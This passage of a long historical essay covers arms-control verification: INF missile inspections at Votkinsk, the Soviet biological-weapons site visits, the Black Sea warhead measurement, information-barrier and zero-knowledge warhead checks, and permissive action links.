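Eight openings a year is not many. Suppose that 80 missiles leave the plant in a year, that h of them are hidden SS-20s, and that inspectors choose at random. The chance of opening at least one SS-20 is

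1 − C(80−h, 8)/C(80, 8),

where C again counts the ways to choose. With one hidden missile the chance is 10 percent, with five it is about 42 percent, and with ten about 67 percent. A government that wanted a useful number of SS-20s would therefore run a serious risk of exposure, though one that wanted a single missile could probably get it out. An X-ray of every canister would close this gap. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so the image only had to show a difference of 20 centimetres.

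Inspectors at missile bases had a simpler test because the missiles there carried warheads, three on an SS-20 and one on an SS-25. The plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons, and some pass through the missile and its canister. Inspectors held a neutron detector at agreed points outside the closed canister and compared its readings with reference measurements from both types of missile. Three warheads give a stronger signal than one, and the signal varies differently from point to point.

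The detector could be crude, and the hosts preferred it that way. If one warhead produced 400 counts in a few minutes, chance would shift the count by about 20 (the square root of 400), while three similar warheads would produce about 1,200, so inspectors could not confuse the two. The detector also did not record a gamma-ray spectrum, which would have revealed much more. This test was no use at Votkinsk because the missiles left the plant without warheads. Lifflander (2015) describes one leaving by rail to be fitted with its warhead elsewhere.

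#### The CargoScan dispute

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, arrived late at Votkinsk. By February 1990 the United States considered it ready for use, but the Soviets disagreed. They asked about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, and they said some technical details did not match the memorandum both governments had signed. Their main concern was that the machine might photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990).

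This concern was reasonable because an X-ray that can find the end of a rocket stage may also show the shape of the fuel inside it, which would help an engineer estimate how the motor performs. The tapes made the problem worse because analysts at home can study them for years, while an inspector who glances into a canister forgets most of what he saw.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, had his inspectors measure it and then asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, and both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. It stayed there under constant American watch until the evening of 9 March, when the Soviets announced they were taking it away. Peterson protested, had photographs taken and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets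 opened. Two more missiles left that day after inspection by hand, without a scan.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the CargoScan machine and its procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine effective, and it was working by the end of the month.

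The Americans had a good legal case, because the treaty gave them the right to an image and a host could postpone inspection indefinitely by continuing to question technical details. But the Soviets never refused to show that the missile was legal. They opened the first canister on request, and it would have been hard to hide an SS-20 from an inspector standing at the open end. This older, cruder method probably kept the dispute over the imaging machine from becoming an accusation of cheating. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk for 13 years, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

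In a more awkward discovery that month, East Germany turned out to have 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect and so no longer had to declare or destroy them, but this explanation did not satisfy Washington. Inspectors could search a declared site thoroughly and still learn nothing about missiles the Soviets had given to an ally.

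### How American plants got ready

American hosts rehearsed with mock inspections in the spring of 1988. For most site inspections, the protocol required the host to get inspectors to the site within nine hours of learning which one they had chosen, and allowed up to an hour for briefings when they arrived. Plant staff could serve among the escorts. Inspectors could not demand to see a room that the smallest banned missile could not get into, so a security officer might keep them out of a whole laboratory by showing that its door was too small.

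In 1990 the Pentagon created a permanent programme for this work, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program. *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996) describes it as led by OSIA, with members from the FBI, the CIA, and the Energy and Commerce Departments. The programme assessed security at individual sites, trained their staff and ran workshops on arms control, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999). The FBI and CIA belonged in the programme because plant managers usually know which of their products are secret but not which ones a foreign intelligence service is trying to get. Inspectors under later treaties would also visit companies that had never built missiles and whose managers had no experience with Soviet inspectors.

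### The visits to Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work with dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. From the 1970s the Soviet Union hid a large weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Western governments suspected this but knew little about it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described work on plague and other diseases on a scale that surprised the officials who questioned him.

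The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately, and he eventually agreed to a visit. In January 1991 a joint team went to four Biopreparat sites, including a bacteriological institute at Obolensk, a virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia and Pasechnik's old institute. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, was in charge of making sure the visitors learned nothing. His memoir *Biohazard* (1999) describes how the staff cleaned out laboratories and rehearsed innocent explanations, and the hosts used up the visitors' time with long speeches, meals and drink.

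David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, described the visits from the visitors' side in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk the hosts kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, citing quarantine rules. Hosts and visitors quarreled over a chamber in which scientists could set off small explosions to study how germs spread through the air. At Pasechnik's institute the hosts said the milling machines, which can grind dried microbes into a powder fine enough to inhale, were for grinding salt.

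At Koltsovo, a member of the technical staff told the visitors that the institute was working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted him. By international agreement, only two laboratories held smallpox, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, so the remark was damaging whether or not the work was for weapons.

The visitors found no bombs or stocks of germs, but they concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. The equipment was far too large and specialised for the purposes the hosts gave, and the hosts could not support their explanations when questioned. Vaccine makers need to grow microbes, but they have little reason to test how an explosion scatters them. The visitors could ask about the right rooms because Pasechnik had told them what the rooms were for. Without his information, they might have mistaken a quarantine notice on a laboratory door for an ordinary precaution.

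Soviet specialists paid a return visit to four American sites in December 1991, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Alibek, one of the visitors, had heard from Soviet officials for years that the Americans were cheating too. He writes that he saw nothing to support this, but that his superiors wanted a report saying otherwise. If he is right, even full access to the sites might not have satisfied Moscow.

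Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials much more than the visitors had discovered, including how the programme had prepared smallpox for use as a weapon. He and Pasechnik agreed on the main point, that Biopreparat existed largely to make weapons, and Russian admissions in 1992 supported them. Some of Alibek's claims about the most advanced research rest mainly on his own word, and he later made a career in biological defence, which a frightening account of the Soviet programme could have helped.

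### The Trilateral Statement and the Pfizer visits

By September 1992, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and had ordered it to stop. That month the United States, Britain and Russia issued the Trilateral Statement, which was intended to settle the matter. It allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings, but visitors had to respect companies' commercial secrets. After the first visits in Russia, the Russians could make comparable visits in the United States and Britain.

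American and British teams visited more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. The Russians then chose sites that included Pfizer's research and production complex at Groton, Connecticut, and the old Vigo plant in Indiana. The US Army had built Vigo during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax, but the plant never made the weapon, and Pfizer, a drug company, later produced antibiotics there. The Russians could fairly ask about the plant's history. They could also use it to argue that the Americans had kept the means to make weapons, which would make Russia's own record look less unusual.

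By most accounts, Pfizer disliked the experience. A drug company has more to fear from a biological inspection than a missile builder has from an inspector taking measurements. Much of an antibiotic factory's value may lie in its strain of microbe, which the company's scientists have spent years improving. A competitor could grow that strain from a single living cell in a sample. Photographs of the equipment could reveal how the company gets so much of the drug from each batch. Being suspected of making germ weapons is also bad for business, even if the inspectors find nothing.

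American drug makers firmly opposed routine inspections once countries began negotiating a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention in the mid-1990s. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information without catching cheats. The companies' worry was genuine, but it may not have had to prevent an agreement. American chemical companies also had trade secrets, and they supported the Chemical Weapons Convention after helping to work out how its inspectors would behave. Chemists could often protect a secret by testing a sample only for listed poisons. Biologists found such a limited test harder to devise, because a dangerous microbe may be present naturally or for legitimate research.

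### When a refusal proves little

How much inspectors can learn from a closed door depends on how often innocent hosts refuse access. Suppose the inspectors start by thinking that there is a 10 percent chance of a violation at a site, and that a guilty host would refuse access nine times out of ten. Their estimate after a refusal is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × r),

where r is the chance that an innocent host would also refuse.

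| Chance that an innocent host refuses | Estimated chance of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 91 percent |
| 50 percent | 17 percent |

At Votkinsk, a host complying with the treaty had almost no reason to keep a canister shut, because the inspectors would see only the end of a missile they already knew about. A refusal would have looked very bad, and the Soviets opened the canister. A drug company has good reasons to refuse a sample, so its refusal is weak evidence of a violation, and a weapons laboratory that looks like a drug company can give the same reasons. Stronger treaty protection for legitimate secrets therefore also makes violations easier to hide.

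Russia never opened its military biological laboratories at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg to the Western teams. The Trilateral Statement had left military sites to a later agreement, and by the mid-1990s the talks had stalled over what Russia would see in return. A military laboratory may have legitimate work to protect, such as research on vaccines for soldiers, and Western governments could not establish from outside whether anything else was going on there. They had learned about Biopreparat from a man who had worked in it, but had no equally good source for the military sites.

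## Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

On 5 July 1989, five American physicists set a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube of a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. Unlike the neutron detectors that INF inspectors carried, which only counted particles, it also recorded the energy of each gamma ray, so it could identify the isotopes in the warhead. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), neither superpower had knowingly allowed foreigners to do this before.

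Moscow wanted a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. Washington, which was ahead in deploying them, said nobody could verify such a limit, and the US Navy refused on principle to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy, which had already set up the private seismic stations together, arranged the test to show that a detector could find a warhead. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, reports that Yuli Khariton, who ran one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, objected strongly and that Gorbachev overruled him.

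### The warhead on the *Slava*

The Soviets removed all the ship's nuclear missiles but one. The night before the test, they told the Americans they could record for only ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. Cochran and his colleague Steve Fetter added "setup and calibration" periods before the official count began and collected about 24 minutes of data. The time limit was a weak control because the officer apparently couldn't tell a calibration from a measurement. (In Columbia University AC4's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, recorded in 2026, Fetter remembers the limit as five minutes.)

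*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports readings from a detector placed 73 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second there, 36 on the adjacent empty tube and 11 on the open deck. The warhead's spectrum had clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which were enough for the Americans to show that the tube held a warhead.

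They also learned that the Soviets must have enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel, because the spectrum contained a trace of uranium-232, which forms in reactors. Low-energy gamma rays from the uranium-235 had reached the detector too. A third of a millimetre of uranium stops most of these rays, so there was almost no heavy metal outside the part of the weapon containing the uranium-235.

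Fetter and colleagues then tried to work out the design by adjusting a simple computer model until it matched the data. The models that matched well had from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, in a shell with an outer radius of 5.4 to 8 centimetres, behind 3 to 10 centimetres of high explosive. They could rule out a core with uranium wrapped directly around the plutonium, but not much else. They concluded that such measurements reveal no sensitive design information if inspectors are limited to a few positions and less than an hour.

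The Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Scientists at Livermore also analyzed the spectrum differently, starting with a library of American warhead designs and looking for the parameters that fitted best. Cochran heard second-hand that they had identified a two-stage "oralloy burner" (oralloy is weapons jargon for highly enriched uranium), and he thought this harmless. But the Russians had a point, because a bomb designer who only has to choose among designs that work faces far fewer unknowns than a physicist starting from nothing. The host can't know how good the other side's library is, or how good it will be in twenty years.

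Fetter and colleagues suggested a detector that would record only a few narrow bands of energy. That would hide most of the spectrum, but two of their proposed bands, at 414 and 769 kiloelectronvolts (keV), both come from plutonium-239. Surrounding material absorbs more of the lower-energy gamma rays, so an inspector could still infer something about what surrounds the plutonium from the ratio between the two.

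The Soviets also revealed a surveillance capability that day, when one of their helicopters detected neutrons from the warhead at up to 76 metres. Some months later, staff at the Kurchatov Institute, which had built the system, told Cochran that they used it to spy on American warships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. If so, the Navy's policy of silence about nuclear weapons on its ships hid less from Moscow than from the public in foreign ports.

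### From detector to light

An information barrier lets the detector record everything but keeps the recording from the inspector. The anti-intrusiveness devices of 1988 could simply block an unwanted signal that arrived before the wanted one. A warhead's gamma rays carry both the fact the two sides have agreed to confirm and secret design information, so a machine has to extract the agreed fact before anyone sees the data.

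Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design of one such machine, the AVNG. American, Russian and international experts specified it for plutonium from dismantled weapons. It works like this:

1. The host places a closed container in a shielded chamber, next to a germanium gamma-ray detector and inside a ring of neutron counters.
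2. Electronics sort the gamma rays by energy and record which neutrons arrive close together.
3. Simple computers calculate the isotopic ratio and the mass of the plutonium. Their programs sit on chips that nobody can rewrite, and they have no hard drives. The data stay in memory that goes blank when the power fails.
4. Another unit compares each result with a threshold that both sides have agreed.
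5. A one-way link passes the answers, and nothing else, to a panel outside, where each appears as a green or red light.

Metal cabinets stop radio signals from getting in or out. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power if anyone opens the system during a secret measurement. For unclassified samples the operators can switch to an open mode, in which inspectors see the full data on a screen. The Russian version could enter this mode only if the container had special grooves cut into it. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) explains that ordinary wear could not produce similar grooves, so nobody could switch to the open mode by accident while measuring a secret item.

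### Attributes and templates

*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of test. An attribute test checks whether an object has agreed properties, such as containing more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A template test checks whether the object's radiation matches that of a reference item, which the inspectors have some other reason to believe is a real warhead.

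The arithmetic of an attribute test is fairly simple. MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001), in *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, give figures for an unclassified American plutonium sphere of 2.2 kilograms. It is 93.5 percent plutonium-239 and 6.0 percent plutonium-240. The Russian AVNG had thresholds of 2 kilograms for the mass and 0.1 for the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. This is how the sphere would fare:

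- The gamma-ray detector compares a peak from plutonium-240 at 642.5 keV with one from plutonium-239 at 646.0 keV. After corrections it finds a ratio of 6.0/93.5, or 0.064. That is below 0.1, so the light for weapons-grade plutonium turns green.
- Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously, about 473.5 times a second in each gram. The neutron counter finds about 62,500 such fissions a second, and 62,500/473.5 gives 132 grams of plutonium-240.
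- Dividing 132 grams by the ratio of 0.064 gives about 2,060 grams of plutonium-239. The two isotopes together come to about 2.19 kilograms, and the mass light turns green.

The machine needs both detectors because the neutron rate depends on the share of plutonium-240 as well as the total mass of plutonium. In plutonium from a power reactor, plutonium-240 might make up 24 percent of the total, and 550 grams of such plutonium would produce the same 62,500 spontaneous fissions a second. The neutron counter also has to distinguish neutrons released by spontaneous fission from those released by further fissions that the first neutrons set off, and from those that come from light elements such as oxygen. It measures how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes, which gives three equations for the three unknowns.

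A green light for mass means only that the object contains more than 2 kilograms. The inspector can't change this threshold. If he could, he could try 5 kilograms, then 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the result, and so on, and ten answers would determine any mass under 10 kilograms to within about 10 grams.

A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium passes attribute tests, so a state could present such lumps for inspection and keep its warheads. An honest host's warhead can also fail the tests, because the inspectors don't know what lies between the plutonium and the detector. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017) addresses this difficulty of characterising an object whose configuration the inspector only partly knows.

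Fetter told his interviewers at Columbia that he had always preferred templates, because a match in the gamma-ray signature gives much more confidence that the object came from a weapon. But a template is worth stealing, because it contains the signature of a real warhead. The host can't let the inspector keep it, and the inspector won't trust one that only the host has held. A match also shows only that the host has two identical objects, so both sides have to accept that the reference warhead used to make the template is genuine. Inspectors might ensure this by picking it at random from a missile on duty.

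### Certification against authentication

Engineers use "certification" for the host's proof that an instrument leaks no secrets, and "authentication" for the inspector's proof that nobody has rigged it. Most measures that help one side obtain its proof worry the other side.

Protecting secrets made faults harder to diagnose. Langner and colleagues describe two American prototypes that developed intermittent problems in secure mode but not in open mode, where engineers could see what was going on. The engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes. A screen showing error codes would have helped, but it would also have created a new way for secrets to leak. Langner and colleagues suggested showing the codes only to the host, through another one-way link, so that the inspector could be sure the host wasn't tampering while reading them.

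Calibration has the same difficulty. The best reference object would be a component from the stockpile, but inspectors who checked it independently would learn classified information about it. They have to use unclassified samples instead, which may be quite unlike the stockpile component.

A host who wanted to cheat might build an instrument that measured these samples correctly but showed a green light for any secret object. The AVNG's designers tried to prevent this by keeping the watchdog separate from the measuring equipment, which receives no signal about whether the object is secret. *AVNG authentication features*, a summary from the Los Alamos side, adds that inspectors should understand the design in detail and that the measurements should be made in random order. A rigged instrument would then have to identify the object in the chamber without outside information.

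Joint design helps because each side can refuse a component it doesn't understand, so engineers tend to remove whatever the measurement doesn't need. But it doesn't prove that the machine in the room matches the drawings. To check that, inspectors can use duplicate units, as the visiting teams did at the nuclear test sites. If the host supplies ten identical instruments, the inspectors can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart before any of them has measured anything secret. Provided that the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it, a host who rigs two or more instruments is certain to be caught, and one who rigs a single instrument has a one in ten chance of the inspectors picking it for use and missing the tampering.

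That proviso is hard to meet with modern microchips. Partly for this reason, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 1970s processor of the Apple II computer, whose circuits are simple and whose makers had no reason to sabotage warhead inspections. To maintain custody, MacArthur and colleagues required that each component get a tamper-indicating seal after authentication and be completely rechecked if anyone lost track of it.

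### The demonstration for Russian visitors in August 2000

In the 1990s the Pentagon helped to pay for a storage site at Mayak, in the Urals, for up to 34 tons of Russian weapons-grade plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, but Russia classified its mass and isotopic composition. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* (Avens, Doyle and Mullen, 2001) describes how the American laboratories tried to show that an information barrier could provide that assurance without revealing the classified data. On 16 August 2000, at Los Alamos, the laboratories let Russian officials watch them measure the classified plutonium core (or "pit") of an American nuclear weapon.

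| Attribute | What the machine checked |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks |
| Weapons-grade | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | Above 500 grams |
| Age | Older or newer than 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | No combined neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide |
| Symmetry | None of eight detector banks more than 15 percent from the average |

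The mass threshold looks very low for a weapon, but the United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams. The Russians therefore could not learn anything about the pit from the light that was not already public.

The Americans first measured two unclassified samples in open mode: some plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Next, the Russians chose the oxide to be measured again, this time in secure mode, to check that the machine gave the same results as before. The Americans also showed that any attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down. Once it was off, the Russians could come up and examine it.

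The pit had the declared characteristics, and no classified information was revealed. This was good evidence for certification but weaker evidence for authentication, because the Americans had built the machine and supplied the pit, and a suspicious visitor could have doubted both. MacArthur and colleagues wrote specifications for a four-attribute version to be built in Russia for Mayak, but the two governments apparently never put one into service there.

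### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had begun a broader effort in 1996. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), its purpose was to work out the technical, legal and financial aspects of IAEA inspections of material released from the two countries' weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons. A leak of design information would have helped more than one rival, and it could have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

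Russian and American officials could have avoided some of the engineering by agreeing to share a few classified facts. Bukharin notes in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material transparency initiatives* that by the late 1990s neither government was prepared to do so, which made technical solutions more important.

The experts showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and then provisionally agreed on requirements for the AVNG. They settled on three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio and a minimum mass. In 2001 they still had no figure for the minimum mass and thought it would probably differ between inventories. They also drafted a model legal agreement and discussed who would pay for the inspections.

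The Initiative ended in 2002 as political priorities changed in both countries, before either government had placed any classified plutonium under the new system. Work on the AVNG continued. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur 2019), the United States paid for the device and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, built it. The Russians put the detectors in what was essentially a shielded room and relied more on software to control access to the data than the Americans had. That may have made authentication harder, because an inspector can more easily see that a cable is missing than check what a program does.

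VNIIEF showed the finished AVNG to an American delegation in June 2009, seven years after the project that needed it had ended. The demonstration used specially made plutonium oxide samples instead of a weapon component. Razinkov and colleagues say that making these samples was one of the most complicated parts of the job. The best test of an information barrier on a real pit therefore remained the one at Los Alamos, which used a machine that the Russian side hadn't built.

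### Zero-knowledge checks

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to compare warheads without ever recording the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one party convinces another that a statement is true and conveys nothing else. (Some proposals for monitoring AI computing borrow from the same field.)

Their method sends a beam of fast neutrons through the warhead to an array of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the design. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total for a genuine warhead to the same figure everywhere. With a total of 5,000 and invented readings, it would look like this:

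| Detector | Host's secret preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Total the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| B | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| C | 2,400 | 2,600 | 5,000 |

A genuine warhead produces a flat picture, from which the inspector learns nothing about the design. Chance makes each total vary by about 71 (the square root of 5,000). This scatter doesn't reveal the design either, provided the preloads vary randomly in the same way, because the total then fluctuates as a single count of 5,000 would, however much of it the host preloaded. If somebody has replaced dense metal with something lighter and detector A gets 1,800 neutrons instead of 1,200, the total is 5,600, which is too high by 600, or more than eight times the normal scatter.

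The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. The inspector therefore chooses at random which preloaded set to use on the object under test and which to use on the reference warhead. A host who prepares one set for each has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection through five independent rounds.

Goldston, Glaser and colleagues tested the idea at Princeton in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to bug. The system detected when someone had changed the pattern of cubes. But fast neutrons are poorly suited to distinguishing between isotopes of the same element, so the system might miss a fake containing the wrong isotope of uranium.

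Researchers at MIT tested for isotopes directly by shining high-energy X-rays through an object onto a foil whose composition only the host knew. Different isotopes absorb different energies, so the signal from the foil depends on both the object and the foil, and the inspector can't easily separate the two. In a 2018 experiment, they could distinguish mock warheads containing depleted uranium from fakes containing lead instead. The method physically encrypts the design but isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a signal that depends partly on the warhead. In 2019 Ezra Engel and Areg Danagoulian tried a related method with neutrons, using molybdenum and tungsten to stand in for the materials of a bomb.

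In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a verification scheme from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. Neutron signals pass through a perforated polyethylene wall that scrambles them, and a deep-learning program then classifies the object as a real warhead or not. The researchers trained the program on simulated weapons. A neural network seems an awkward choice, since an inspector from a rival state would have to trust results that even the network's makers often can't explain.

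All the comparison methods still need a reference warhead that both sides accept. If the host accidentally sets a genuine warhead down slightly crooked, the picture is no longer flat, and the pattern of errors reveals something about the edges of the parts inside. A view from only one direction can miss a fake that has the same amount of material along the beam, so the inspectors need several angles, each with its own chance of misalignment. The published experiments have used stand-ins, and for a real warhead, weapons engineers would have to agree to point a neutron or X-ray source at an object full of high explosive.

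### Why no treaty has used one

No treaty has yet used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge check to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. Inspectors used neutron detectors under the INF Treaty to distinguish one type of missile from another. Under New START, signed in 2010, they could use similar detectors to check a host's claim that an object was not nuclear, a much easier task because there is no secret to protect.

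The engineering problems probably don't explain this record. The treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors can count without knowing what is inside a warhead. Governments have never agreed to a limit that would require confirming the warheads themselves, and they have sometimes moved to get rid of weapons without waiting for verification. After the Black Sea experiment, Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies move their tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Powell replied in December 1989 with several objections, including that nobody had found an effective way to verify such a step. Less than two years later, Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take these weapons off their surface ships, and both sides did so without inspections.

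## Helping a rival make its weapons safer

A nuclear weapon does the same damage whether a president orders its launch or a mutinous officer fires it. Every nuclear state therefore has a selfish reason to want its enemies' weapons well guarded and hard to set off without permission, and the United States sometimes knew how to help. A counterintelligence officer could object that an engineer who explains a safety device may have to explain part of the weapon around it. Another objection is that an enemy who trusts his weapons more may deploy more of them.

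### A lock inside the bomb

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who later toured Lop Nur, said the idea was his. In a 2005 interview with the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he described visiting NATO bases in Europe in the late 1950s with the congressional committee on atomic energy. Allied pilots there had American bombs on their aircraft and could take off within minutes. At one base, the American guard was a soldier of 18 or 19 with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots simply got into their planes, and decided the arrangement was ridiculous.

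Agnew proposed an electronic lock inside the weapon. He and Don Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, demonstrated a rough model to the committee. The model didn't work. The green light came on when the red one should have, so Agnew changed his commentary to match the lights and didn't tell the committee. The committee's staff director then pushed the project forward.

Many officers strongly opposed the lock. They thought it showed that Washington did not trust them, and they asked what would happen if the code never reached them. Agnew replied that they were not supposed to attack without the code.

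President Kennedy settled the argument in June 1962 with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. He acted on advice from Jerome Wiesner, the scientist who had briefed the previous administration after a Pugwash meeting. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser had already stopped further weapons shipments to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a deranged person might try to fire one.

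The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) likewise said in a talk that the original motive for the lock was fear of America's own allies. It also guards against terrorists, enemy states and American troops who go rogue or act under pressure.

Suppose such a lock takes a four-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong guesses. A thief who knows everything about the lock except the code has ten chances in 10,000 of guessing it, or 0.1 percent. The owner therefore loses very little by telling an enemy that the lock exists. The thief would do better to bypass the lock by finding another way to send the arming signal. Designers try to make this as awkward as possible, and Bellovin quotes one who compared it to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The owner has more reason to hide the lock's position and the signals it interrupts, because these would show a rival how the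 weapon arms and how to bypass the lock. There may be cryptographic secrets too. Bellovin mentions a claim that Kennedy's order led the National Security Agency to invent public-key cryptography.

Agnew did not think any lock was perfect. He said that people who had a weapon to themselves for long enough could bypass its lock, but they could not just grab the weapon and use it.

### Safer for whom

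Air Force general John Stevenson liked the lock because it let him disperse his weapons among his forces, which would worry an enemy. He told Agnew that without it he had to keep them under guard in one place, because somebody might use them without orders.

Suppose a lock removes 90 percent of the risk that someone will fire a given weapon in the field without orders. If the owner then fields five times as many weapons, the total risk still falls by half (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). If it fields more than ten times as many, the total risk is higher than before it had the lock. Either way, its enemy has many more weapons to find in a war. But dispersal can also make a crisis less dangerous, since an owner that expects its weapons to survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire them early.

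The officers who asked what would happen if the code never came had identified a real weakness, because an enemy who knows that weapons need a code has a reason to attack the headquarters and radio links that send it. Officials who describe their own locks in detail may therefore be showing a rival what to attack. A state that receives a lock has to worry that the supplier kept a way to jam it. Engineers designing information barriers faced the same problem. Sharing the idea and letting the rival build its own lock is much safer for both sides.

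What counts as safe also depends on who is judging. A Pakistani brigadier assured Agnew that Pakistan had good control of its weapons because it kept the warheads separate from the missiles. Agnew thought this was bad because the missiles, with a range of about 600 miles, could not reach the United States, but someone could steal a separate warhead with a pickup truck. An Indian general would probably have preferred the brigadier's arrangement because it makes a sudden launch harder.

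### What Washington told Moscow

In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration let the Soviets know that the locks existed and what they were for, hoping that Moscow would build its own. The idea itself was unclassified, according to Agnew. Moscow had reason to welcome the news because some of the bombs were on West German aircraft. The Soviets learned that some American weapons would not work without a message from higher command, but they would probably have found that out anyway once the locks were in service across NATO.

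Thirty years later, Washington considered a much fuller exchange. Hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and some of the Soviet republics wanted a say in the use of the nuclear weapons on their soil. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush proposed talks on the safety, security and command of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a Pentagon draft dated 8 November, set out what the two sides might discuss about command. Pentagon officials wanted to know who now had the political authority to use Soviet weapons, and whether the same people had the technical means.

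They did not expect to teach the Soviets much, because they wrote that Soviet controls were possibly tighter than American ones. They hoped to copy any useful Soviet innovations. Their aims also included gathering information about the Soviet system, although they worried that the talks might expose weaknesses in the American one.

The main protection was to start with harmless topics. The two sides would first exchange lists of command and control terms, similar to the glossary that American and Chinese scientists published in 2008. They would then describe their command structures in general terms, and perhaps visit each other's national command centres. If this went well, they could discuss how each side inspected its system and, within limits, the standards and design philosophy behind its controls on use. American officials would first "red-team" each topic by having colleagues play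 the adversary and look for ways to exploit it. They would drop any subject the Soviets were reluctant to discuss. They had already ruled out joint control over launches, an idea the Soviets had raised, because they considered it clearly against American interests.

Some of the topics had a second purpose. The Americans hoped, for example, that explaining how the United States consulted its NATO allies about nuclear weapons would help them probe what Moscow and the republics intended to do with their own, which is close to elicitation. Another proposal was to look for signs that would show whether the link between the lawful leaders and the weapons was intact. Such a sign would be reassuring during a coup, but it would also show an attacker when the link had broken.

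The draft also says that the United States might have to keep details of the Soviet system from third parties, a kind of protection that is rare in counterintelligence. Anyone who learned how to defeat Soviet controls would endanger Americans as well.

### China's request

In 1982 Agnew came back from China with a request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

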